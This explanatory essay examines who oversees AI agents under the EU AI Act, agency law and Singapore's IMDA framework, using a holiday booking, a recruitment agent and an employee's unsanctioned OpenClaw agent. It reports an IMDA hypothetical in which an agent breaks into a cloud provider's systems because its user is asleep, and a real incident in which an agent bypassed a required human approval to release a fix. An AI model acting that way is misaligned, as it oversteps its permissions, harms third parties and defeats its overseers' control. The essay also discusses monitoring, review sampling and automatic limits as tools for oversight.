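# Who counts as the human overseer of an AI agent: provider, deployer or user

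## What an overseer does, and the roles the law recognises

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a payment account or another agent. An agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves any action to the person who asked. Human oversight means watching such a system while it is in use, with the understanding, authority, means and time to correct or stop it. The overseer is the person or organisation that has this job. A statute or contract may assign the job, or it may fall to whoever is in a position to act. Laws on human oversight are mostly written for organisations that run a system and put trained staff in charge of it. But people also use agents in private life, employees use them without their firms' knowledge, and agents use other agents. In these cases it is often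 unclear who the overseer is, or whether there is one.

### Who has a hold over one booking

Suppose a woman asks her personal agent to book a long weekend in Lisbon for under €600. The agent compares flights and hotels, logs in to her accounts and pays with her card. At least six kinds of party have some control over the result. A model developer trained the language model that does the planning. Another company may have built the agent around that model, writing its standing instructions and deciding when it must wait for her approval. A platform company may supply the kit used to build the agent. A toolmaker supplies the component that turns the model's choices into clicks and keystrokes on a web page. The woman wrote the request and provided her card number. The airline and the hotel own the websites the agent has to use, so they can try to block it.

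In March 2026 a US federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm FKKS, quotes the court's reasoning that Comet accessed the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". By June the dispute was before a federal appeals court.

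The fullest list of what each party can do about an agent is in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), by a group of lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives whom Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together. The group found that model developers have the most power over an agent's basic behaviour but know the least about what people will use it for. Parties closer to the task know more about its use but have less power to change the system. The toolmaker cannot control when the agent calls the tool. The user can write instructions, watch, and approve or refuse actions, but cannot repair a design flaw. One company can have several of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own agent to the public.

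The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts these parties into fewer roles. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or commissions one, and supplies it "under its own name or trademark", for money or free of charge (Article 3(3)). A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity" (Article 3(4)). The Lisbon booking therefore has two providers, one for the model and one for the agent, but it may have no deployer, because the woman is going on holiday and the definition excludes personal use. If her employer's travel desk used the same agent to book a sales trip, the employer would be the deployer. A firm that builds an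 agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

The word "user" is wider and covers the individual who gives the agent its task, at work or in private life. The Act's term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and several other commercial roles, but not private users. A third party is anyone the agent affects who neither supplied nor used it. The Act's preamble recognises that a system "may affect persons other than the deployer" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 13 Deployer*).

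None of these definitions mentions agents, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says they don't need to. In the Commission's view, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface, which makes it an AI system, so the existing rules for systems and models apply. The Commission chose the word "typically" deliberately because no law defines an agent, and it calls its thinking "only preliminary". According to MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, a reply from the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, to a member of parliament left people asking whether agents always qualify as AI systems.

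Even if the Commission is right about what an agent is, it has not settled who oversees one. The Act's oversight duties (Article 14 for providers, Article 26 for deployers) cover only high-risk systems, meaning those in uses that the Act lists, which include recruitment and credit scoring but not booking a holiday. The duties start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

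### Where the agent runs

A hosted agent runs on its provider's servers. The provider can record each step the agent takes, change its standing instructions quickly, and suspend one account or all of them. A self-hosted agent runs on a machine that its user controls and usually calls another company's model.

OpenClaw is the best-known self-hosted agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, under another name, as free and open-source software, and a foundation now looks after the project. An owner installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to a model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and sends it instructions through a messaging app like Signal or Telegram. It can work with the owner's email, calendar and other accounts. The IMDA group singled it out because it has broad access to a user's device by default.

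The oversight roles change if the woman in the example uses OpenClaw. Steinberger and the foundation publish the code but cannot switch off copies that other people run. The company that provides the model receives whatever text the agent sends it and can close the account, which stops the agent until its owner connects another model. She could also run an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has released for download, on her own machine. The developer would then have no access to cut off, as IMDA notes of such models. Only the woman can watch or stop the agent directly, and she delegated the task so that she would not have to attend to it.

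The provider is also harder to identify. A publisher that gives software away can still be a provider under Article 3(3), though the Act has separate exemptions for open-source systems. An owner who rewrites half of the instructions has built part of the agent herself. OpenClaw agents can also be hosted. Tencent and other Chinese companies have announced services based on OpenClaw, and an agent that runs on a company's servers is a hosted agent whatever code it uses.

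### Oversight, liability and authority

Suppose a woman's AI agent books a non-refundable airline ticket for the wrong weekend. An overseer's job is to catch the mistake before the payment goes through. Liability concerns who bears the cost. Authority concerns whose act the booking legally was, and so whether the woman has a contract with the airline. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three, because in a well-run office the same manager may supervise a clerk, authorise the clerk's purchases and take the blame for mistakes.

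A small Canadian case shows the difference between them. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller who had already flown could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced rate. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the company could update the chatbot.

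The airline still refused to pay, arguing that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for all the information on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

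Rivers does not ask in his reasons who was watching the chatbot. His finding on reasonable care comes close, but it concerns the accuracy of what the chatbot told customers, and he reached it without learning what kind of system this was, because the airline gave no information about it. The parties agreed that no employee took part in the conversation. The first sign that anyone at the company had noticed the error comes three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of it. This is a small-claims decision about software that only gave information, so it carries little weight as a precedent for agents. It does establish that a tribunal can decide who pays, and exactly how much, without finding out whether anyone oversaw the system.

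Legislators have since begun to bar the defence that Rivers read into Air Canada's case. FKKS explain that under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) concludes more broadly that American courts and regulators will generally look to the people and companies behind an agent. That seems right, but it rules out only the software. Half a dozen companies and a user were behind the Lisbon booking, and this conclusion does not identify which of them should have been monitoring the agent.

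The law governing authority to act for someone else is called agency law. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a standard summary of the American rules, agency arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal did. Under the doctrine of ratification, a court may treat a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act as having authorised it after the fact. Software cannot be an agent in this sense, because an agent must be a legal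 person, able to hold rights and owe duties. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter or a fax machine. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, and if it malfunctions in a way that nobody foresaw, the consequences in agency law are the same as for any other broken instrument. British law also treats agency as a relationship between two persons, according to TSP's *AI and agency law* (2025).

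The typewriter comparison dates from a time when programs kept within limits that a programmer had written down, and it fits AI agents less well. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case that the IMDA group discussed, trading algorithms in Singapore had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a technical glitch. The majority held the trades binding, and judged whether the party that gained had known of the mistake by what its programmer knew when he wrote the code. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but an AI agent may make a choice that neither its programmer nor its user contemplated, and the group left open whose knowledge a court should then examine. FKKS also regard the law as unsettled on when a consumer's agent binds the consumer.

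The definition of agency includes the word "control", but it does not require actual oversight. Under one of the Restatement's rules on employees, it is enough that the principal "has the right to control" how the work gets done, so an employer who never checks the work is still the employer. Kolt (2026), who uses agency law and the economics of delegation to examine AI agents, warns that even when principals do monitor, this may not be effective for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

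### Four questions to ask of any agent

A better way to identify the overseer is to ask who sets the agent's limits, who can see what it does, who can stop it in time, and who must answer for it. Asking only who is responsible is too broad.

Different parties can set an agent's limits, see what it does, stop it and answer for it, because each of these depends on something different. Whoever writes the agent's instructions and grants its permissions sets its limits, and several parties do this at different layers. Who can see what it does depends on where it runs and who receives its records. Stopping it requires a technical means and a person who is awake and can act fast enough. Contracts, statutes and courts determine who must answer for it, and they can hold someone liable who had no part in the other three. An overseer in the full sense must be able to set limits, see and stop, but legal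 responsibility can rest with another party, as it may have done in the Air Canada case.

The IMDA group considered a hypothetical case in which the answers differ. Alice uses a personal assistant from Company Y and tells it, with every new task, to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step that she has not already authorised. One day she asks it to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document stored with a cloud company, Z, whose servers are down for maintenance. The agent breaks into Z's systems to get them, which lengthens the outage and exposes the files of other customers, some of whom then suffer identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the break-in as high-impact, and so a matter for Alice, but adds that she is asleep and that the class may fill up.

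Alice set limits on the agent, as did Y through its terms and the agent's design, and the model developer through training. Alice could have seen what was happening only by staying up to watch the agent, which would have defeated the purpose of using it, and the group doubted that the law should expect this of an ordinary user. Y might have seen it if it was monitoring the agent. Z was in a position to stop the intrusion and had taken industry-standard precautions, but they failed. Y's terms made Alice responsible for the agent's actions, but Z and the people whose data leaked never signed those terms. The group did not agree on who should compensate them if everyone along the chain had taken reasonable care.

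The story is invented, but one participant described a similar real incident. An agent at a software company had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change before it went live. The company had already settled that he was the overseer, but he was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix.

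## A company that runs a recruitment agent day and night

A hypothetical logistics company with warehouses in several EU countries receives 3,000 job applications a day, at all hours, and has bought an agent to deal with them. The agent reads each CV against the job description, ranks the applicants, holds a first interview by chat, books further interviews in recruiters' calendars and drafts invitation and rejection emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists these as the usual tasks of a recruitment agent and places such agents among the AI Act's high-risk systems, under point 4(a) of Annex III.

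A recruitment agent's category is clear, unlike that of many other uses of AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites an expert study that could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of the 106 uses it examined. The roles are clear too, since the software company that sold the agent is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The employer also knows that the agent is running, which it may not know when staff bring their own agents. The Act's model of oversight should therefore work for this agent if it works for any.

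### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text in force since 27 July 2026, requires a provider to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. For job applicants, the main risk is unfair discrimination.

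The Act requires human oversight in addition to its other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14(2) directs overseers particularly to the risks that remain after these requirements have been applied.

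Under Article 14(3), the provider can arrange oversight in two ways, and may use both. It can build measures into the agent, such as a control that blocks all outgoing email. It can also identify measures for the employer to carry out, such as reviewing every rejection where the agent reported low confidence. Either way, the measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

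Article 14(4) lists five things the human overseers must be able to do. Under point (a), they must be able to understand what the agent can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. A recruiter should know, for instance, that the agent may misread an unusual career. The software company X0PA, whose recruitment agents are a case study in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), trains its users to expect that failure.

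Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. That is a modest requirement, because a recruiter may know that she trusts the scores too much and keep doing so at the end of a long shift. Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. If the agent gives an applicant a score of 82, the recruiter needs to know whether that is a probability, a rank or a number with no fixed meaning.

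Under point (d) the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the agent, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing a rejection is easy before the email goes out and may be impossible once someone else has the job. Point (e) requires a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not describe a safe state for a recruitment agent. Presumably unread applications would stay marked as waiting, not rejected, and any applicant in the middle of a chat interview would be told what had happened.

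Article 14(4) requires that an overseer be able to do five things, all "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider has met this requirement if a competent recruiter could have caught the mistake, but whether anyone was looking depends on the employer.

### What the employer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the company must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The legal overseers are therefore individual members of staff, but the company remains responsible for appointing and equipping them. A junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to halt the agent lacks authority. The Act does not define support, but it presumably includes enough time to do the job.

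A practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, has a more useful arrangement for an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the developers monitor the system and manage changes to it, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. An employer that copied this for recruitment would have a named manager whose job included giving the reviewers enough hours.

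Article 26 also requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions for use and to make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. The employer must keep any of the agent's logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. It must also monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that the agent, used as instructed, may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

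Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the employer does not have to carry out the oversight measures the provider specified. On their reading, the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and the duty to monitor requires the employer only to observe passively and suspend use if a risk appears. This seems too generous to the employer. Article 26(3) preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording assumes the employer will implement the measures and leaves open only how. And if the provider has written the measures into the instructions for use, an employer that skips them breaks Article 26(1). The criticism has some force, though, because the Act never states the duty outright, and the employer's duty will be unclear if the provider's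 instructions are vague.

None of this applies yet. The duties would have started on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for systems in Annex III as 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this includes employment. AI built into products that already have their own safety legislation has until 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the duties because late technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

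The Omnibus also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now have to take measures to help them learn about it. The Omnibus kept the stricter wording on overseers, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the consolidated text. From December 2027 the company will still need trained people to oversee the agent, regardless of what training it gives the rest of its staff.

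The provider and the employer will then share control of the agent fairly clearly. The provider sets the outer limits through the design and the instructions, and the employer sets the rest by deciding which mailboxes and calendars the agent may use. The employer can see what the agent does to the extent that it receives the logs. It can stop the agent, and so can the provider if it hosts the agent. Both must answer to a regulator. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over a provider that developed both the agent and the general-purpose model inside it, with some exceptions that do not include recruitment. That power covers the employer only if the employer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. Otherwise a national authority supervises the employer, and two regulators may examine the same mistake.

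### How many people it takes

Article 26 does not specify how many overseers are needed. The agent works 168 hours a week. If a full-time employee works 38, keeping one overseer on duty at all times takes 168 ÷ 38, or about 4.4 people. A large employer can afford that many, though holidays and illness raise the number needed.

One reviewer on duty at a time, however, can check only a small share of the decisions. At 3,000 a day, the agent makes one every 29 seconds on average. If properly reviewing an application and the agent's score and reasons takes four minutes, a reviewer gets through 15 an hour. With someone on duty around the clock, that is 360 a day, or 12 per cent of the total. Reviewing every decision would take 200 hours a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts. Because the agent also works at weekends, the company would need about 37 full-time reviewers.

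The volume and the four minutes per application are both assumptions, and the result is proportional to each. At one minute per application the daily total falls to 50 hours, but a reviewer who takes one minute is probably reading the agent's summary and not the CV. With 37 reviewers, the company would be paying for most of a conventional recruitment department as well as the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that effective oversight of agents in general can cost so much that it removes the reason for having one.

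The Act probably doesn't require anyone to read all 3,000. For remote biometric identification, which includes picking out faces in a crowd, Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with an exception for some police and border uses. The Act has no equivalent rule for recruitment, so on an ordinary reading Article 14 lets an employer leave some decisions unread. Data protection law may be stricter. Nannini and colleagues note that recruitment agents also come under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. An employer that let the agent reject people with no human involvement could comply with Article 14 of the Act and still breach Article 22.

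### Checking less than everything

The company can be short of reviewing time, and it can be short of someone awake at 3 a.m. Different arrangements help with each.

Reviewing only a sample of decisions saves time. A 5 per cent sample of the day's decisions is 150 applications, which take ten hours to read. If the agent mishandles 30 of the 3,000, the sample will contain one or two of them on an average day, and has a 79 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the reviewers recognise mistakes when they see them, the company will learn within a few days that something is wrong. But on an average day, 28 or 29 of the 30 wronged applicants will get no correction unless somebody goes back to find them.

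A large enough sample can also reveal a pattern that no single file shows. Gardhouse and colleagues recall the recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after discovering that it systematically marked down CVs mentioning women's activities. A recruiter reading those rejections one at a time might have found each one defensible. Sampling fits the monitoring in Article 14(4)(a) well. It is compatible with point (d) as long as the overseer can select and override any decision, even though she will never look at most of them.

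An employer that requires human approval for serious actions has to decide which actions count as serious. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions and for irreversible actions, such as sending communications. Applied literally, that would require a recruiter to approve every rejection email, which would again take the 25 shifts. X0PA keeps its human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. If the logistics company's recruiters approved only the 300 people a day whom the agent wanted to invite, they would need 20 hours. But nobody would have read the files of the other 2,700 applicants, who have the most to lose from a mistake. An approval step satisfies point (d) only for the decisions that pass through it, so the employer needs another way to satisfy it for the rest.

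Alarms take little reviewing time. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts or repeated failures to use a tool, statistical methods to detect unusual behaviour, and other agents as monitors. A recruitment agent could trigger an alarm if it rejected 400 people in ten minutes, or if the share of women on its shortlists suddenly dropped. Somebody still has to respond, so at night the company needs a person on shift or a person on call who can reach the stop button. Without either, the alarm does not amount to human oversight under Article 14.

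Automatic limits can remove the need for the night shift. The agent might rank applications at any hour but hold every outgoing message until recruiters arrive at eight. IMDA advises organisations to deny actions by default when no supervisor is reachable. It also advises them to enforce limits in the software that gives the agent its tools, because an agent may not follow a written instruction not to use a tool. This arrangement suits recruitment because applicants lose little by waiting until morning to hear a decision made overnight. Chat interviews are an exception because they happen live, so the company would have to limit them to staffed hours or accept that some will run unsupervised.

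Under Article 14(3), measures built into the system count as oversight measures, so limits of this kind help the provider comply. They are not enough on their own, because Article 14(4) requires that people be able to understand the system, interpret and override its output, and stop it. A limit that works with nobody present doesn't give anyone those abilities.

A sensible employer would combine these arrangements. Suppose it holds messages overnight, approves the 300 invitations, reviews the 270 rejections about which the agent was least confident, and samples 150 decisions of any kind. That takes 48 hours of staff time a day, or six shifts instead of 25. It is probably enough under Articles 14 and 26 if the provider's instructions permit it and the reviewers actually spend four minutes on each file. The duties do not apply yet, so no court has tested this reading. A European technical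 standard on logging, transparency and human oversight may make it easier to judge. According to Nannini and colleagues, the standard was a working draft in January 2026, and the standards bodies aimed to finish the whole series in the last quarter of the year.

### Whether people can follow the agent at all

The calculations so far hold only if a reviewer can learn what she needs from a file in four minutes. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that she can. They argue that Article 14(4) assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions, and that this kind of control is difficult to establish over agents. They repeat Kolt's warning about speed, scale and uninterpretable decisions, and note that several agents may be interacting at once. An automatic stop mechanism works only for events that somebody specified in advance. Rolling a system back requires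 a safe earlier state, which may not exist if the agent has taken irreversible actions.

They also point out that the company selling a recruitment agent has usually built it on another company's model. The seller must help overseers interpret outputs and detect failures, but the Act does not oblige the model developer to give the seller enough detail to do that.

The logistics company can easily halt the agent by cutting off its access to email and calendars. Reversing its actions is also manageable if messages wait in a queue. Understanding its decisions is harder. X0PA gives users matching scores and a rationale for each ranking, which is the right kind of information, but IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain what it did. Even with more reviewers, a recruiter could read a fluent and reasonable account of why an applicant was unsuitable, agree with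 it, and approve a rejection that had some other cause.

An agent can also go wrong over many steps that each look acceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude found products that employees wanted and adjusted its stock. It also repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave employees steep discounts when they prompted it to, and ended the month at a loss. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Performance in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

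Anthropic's experiment did not measure how well people catch an agent's mistakes, so an employer cannot use it to predict how good its reviewers will be. But it does give employers reason for caution. A recruiter who sees a single discount or lenient score may have no cause to object, and an agent that did well in a pilot with one group of people may do badly with another.

One reply to Gardhouse and colleagues is that oversight comes in degrees. Singapore has developed this idea furthest, in voluntary guidance for companies. The government launched the first version of its framework in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and released version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

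The framework has four levels of human involvement, from closest to loosest. At the first, the agent proposes actions and a person reviews and approves each one. At the second, the agent and the person work together, and the person approves significant steps and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails. At the fourth, the agent operates without approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards. One agent can work at several levels. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval, but by default it needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. The logistics company could likewise let its agent sort applications freely and supervise more closely what it sends.

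The Act allows the degree of oversight to vary, because its oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the risk and its five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". To that extent, Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 14(4) a little too rigidly. But this flexibility does not always favour the employer. The Act classes recruitment as high-risk, and Article 14(3) also requires the measures to match the system's level of autonomy, which suggests that a more autonomous agent needs more oversight. Singapore's scale defines a more autonomous agent as one with less human involvement. An employer that gave its recruitment agent the loosest level on that scale and relied on occasional audits would struggle to justify its oversight as commensurate.

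IMDA also recommends monitoring the reviewers, which may be the most useful part of the framework for a company with six shifts of them. An organisation should track how long reviewers take, because very short times may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. If they spend forty seconds on files that need four minutes, the company has a problem that won't appear on its organisational chart. It should also track how often reviewers reject or change what the agent did. This rate is harder to interpret, because a low one may mean either that reviewers are approving everything or that the agent is good. Slipping in a few applications with known mistakes would help the company tell which.

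Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept more of the objection. They agree that stepping in on individual actions defeats the purpose of having an agent, and they think reviewing broad patterns catches some harms only after they have happened. They propose moving much of the oversight to before the agent acts. The person or organisation in charge writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the rules, constraints and values the agent must work within and when it must hand a matter to a person. After the agent acts, people inspect its logs and justifications and revise the agenda for the next round.

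The idea draws on older research about people who supervise automated machinery. That research divides the supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. People are worst at monitoring over long periods, because their attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. Baum and colleagues therefore put more of the effort into planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, at dozens of items an hour. The logistics company's agent makes 125 decisions an hour, so the case for planning ahead is at least as strong.

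For recruitment, the agenda might bar the agent from rejecting anyone because of a gap in employment, list which qualifications count as equivalent, and require the agent to pass any applicant with a foreign diploma to a recruiter. It might also require the agent to stop if its shortlists start to differ sharply from those recruiters have drawn up themselves. Writing these rules down is worthwhile even for a company that reviews every file, because human recruiters learn much of this from colleagues and an agent doesn't have that chance.

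Baum and colleagues think this is arguably still oversight in the sense of Article 14, because they count setting the task and the later inspection as part of the period in which the agent is in use. The wording of the Act partly supports them, since a well-written agenda makes it easier to understand the agent and to notice when it departs from its instructions. But Article 14(4) also covers stopping the agent while it runs, and somebody must be there to receive whatever it passes on. Baum and colleagues do not dispute this, and present planning as a complement to live intervention. An agenda can therefore reduce the 200 hours of reviewing, but the employer still needs someone who can be reached whenever the agent can do something that matters.

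Planning ahead only works for problems that somebody has thought of, a weakness that Gardhouse and colleagues identified in automatic stop mechanisms. Probably nobody at Amazon would have thought to write a rule against marking down women's activities before discovering that the tool did it. Inspection can reveal such a fault, and the company can then correct the agenda, but this mostly helps later applicants.

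Baum and colleagues want the organisation in charge to remain answerable for such failures even when it was not at fault, because it had the earlier opportunity to take precautions. They mean moral answerability, a duty to explain oneself to the people affected, which does not settle who pays. They also distinguish the ways the scheme can fail: the employer may leave something out of the agenda, the agent may misinterpret it or not comply with it, or the reviewers may miss the failure in the logs. Knowing which of these happened helps to establish who is responsible, and the obvious place to look is the logs, which the employer must keep for at least six months.

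That depends on being able to trace what the agent did and how its behaviour has changed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, an employer should stop using such an agent for recruitment, however many reviewers it can afford.

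## An employee who brings a personal agent to work

An accountant at a building-supplies company in Lyon is months behind on collecting unpaid invoices. One Sunday, without asking anyone at the company, she installs OpenClaw on her own laptop, connects it to her work mailbox, and tells it through Telegram to chase every customer who is late. By Monday afternoon the agent has sent 60 reminders in her name. It attached the wrong spreadsheet to one, and the customer who received it can now read what 40 others owe. Several of those are self-employed builders, and one loses a bank loan after the news spreads.

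Unlike the logistics company, which chose its recruitment agent and knew when it was running, the building-supplies company did not choose this agent and may not know it exists, even though the agent is doing the company's work with the company's data.

The accountant sets the agent's limits, mostly by keeping the defaults. OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the user account that installs it, according to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), so it can open any file on the laptop that she can. If she clicks "allow" on a permission screen to give it access to the mailbox, that access lasts until somebody revokes it. The agent may then pass her customers' emails to the company that supplies its model.

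Her employer will have trouble seeing any of this. Nudge Security, a security company, analysed data from its customers' systems and found that agents often run on the credentials of the employee who set them up. "Your logs show the employee, not the agent," the company warns in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026). The agent's own log may not help either, because OpenClaw by default keeps it in a temporary folder that the computer empties at each restart. If her employer found out, it could cut the connection or lock her account. Until then, only the accountant, who has meetings all Monday, can stop the agent.

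### How common this is

Most surveys ask about unapproved AI tools of every kind, so they count people who paste text into a chatbot as well as people who connect an agent. In the largest recent one, the computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026) reports that between a fifth and a third of them used AI outside the IT department's control.

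Other surveys have produced higher figures. The security company BlackFog paid Sapio Research to survey 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States in November 2025, and 49 per cent said they used AI tools that their employer had not approved (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). The figure was 59 per cent in the news site Cybernews's August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed Americans, according to MarketingProfs. The careers website Resume Now surveyed 1,020 employees in May 2026 and found that 76 per cent had used "personally sourced" AI tools for work (HRD, *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*).

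Chance doesn't explain a spread from a fifth to three-quarters, since a random sample of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points. The surveys asked different questions of different people. The Resume Now figure is a poor measure of rule-breaking, because an employee may be allowed to use a tool she found herself. Lenovo asked only about large employers, so its range is probably the safest to use for them, though Lenovo and BlackFog both sell to companies that worry about this problem.

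The closest figure to what the accountant did also comes from the BlackFog survey. Rowe reports in *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’* that 51 per cent had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval or oversight, though a connected tool is not necessarily an agent. In 2026, AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, surveyed 750 enterprise leaders with Osterman Research. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 21.1 per cent of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. The share that could not tell whether staff were using unsanctioned AI tools of any kind had risen from 6.3 to 17.6 per cent in a year.

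### Who the deployer is

Article 3(4) of the AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority". The deployer here could be the accountant, or it could be the company, because the work is professional. There could also be no deployer, because the company never put the agent under its authority.

The least convincing of these answers is that nobody is the deployer. The definition of a deployer covers individuals, except in private life. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) treat an activity as professional if the person gains a regular economic benefit from it or is otherwise involved in an occupation. Chasing debts owed to her employer is part of the accountant's occupation, even on a Sunday and on her own laptop. The exemption for private use therefore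 doesn't apply, and either she or the company should be the deployer.

The European Commission explains "authority" as assuming responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is actually used. It adds in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that authority does not necessarily require technical control, as long as the deployer decides what the system is used for and how. So the company can't avoid being the deployer merely because the agent runs on a machine it doesn't own. But authority still requires a decision to deploy the agent, and only the accountant made one that Sunday.

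Both sets of guidelines also say that employees working under the company's control are not separate deployers. The 2025 version adds the condition that they act "within the procedures" of the company, and the 2026 version that they act under its "instructions". Neither explains the status of an employee who ignores either. The natural inference is that she can be the deployer herself, but the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

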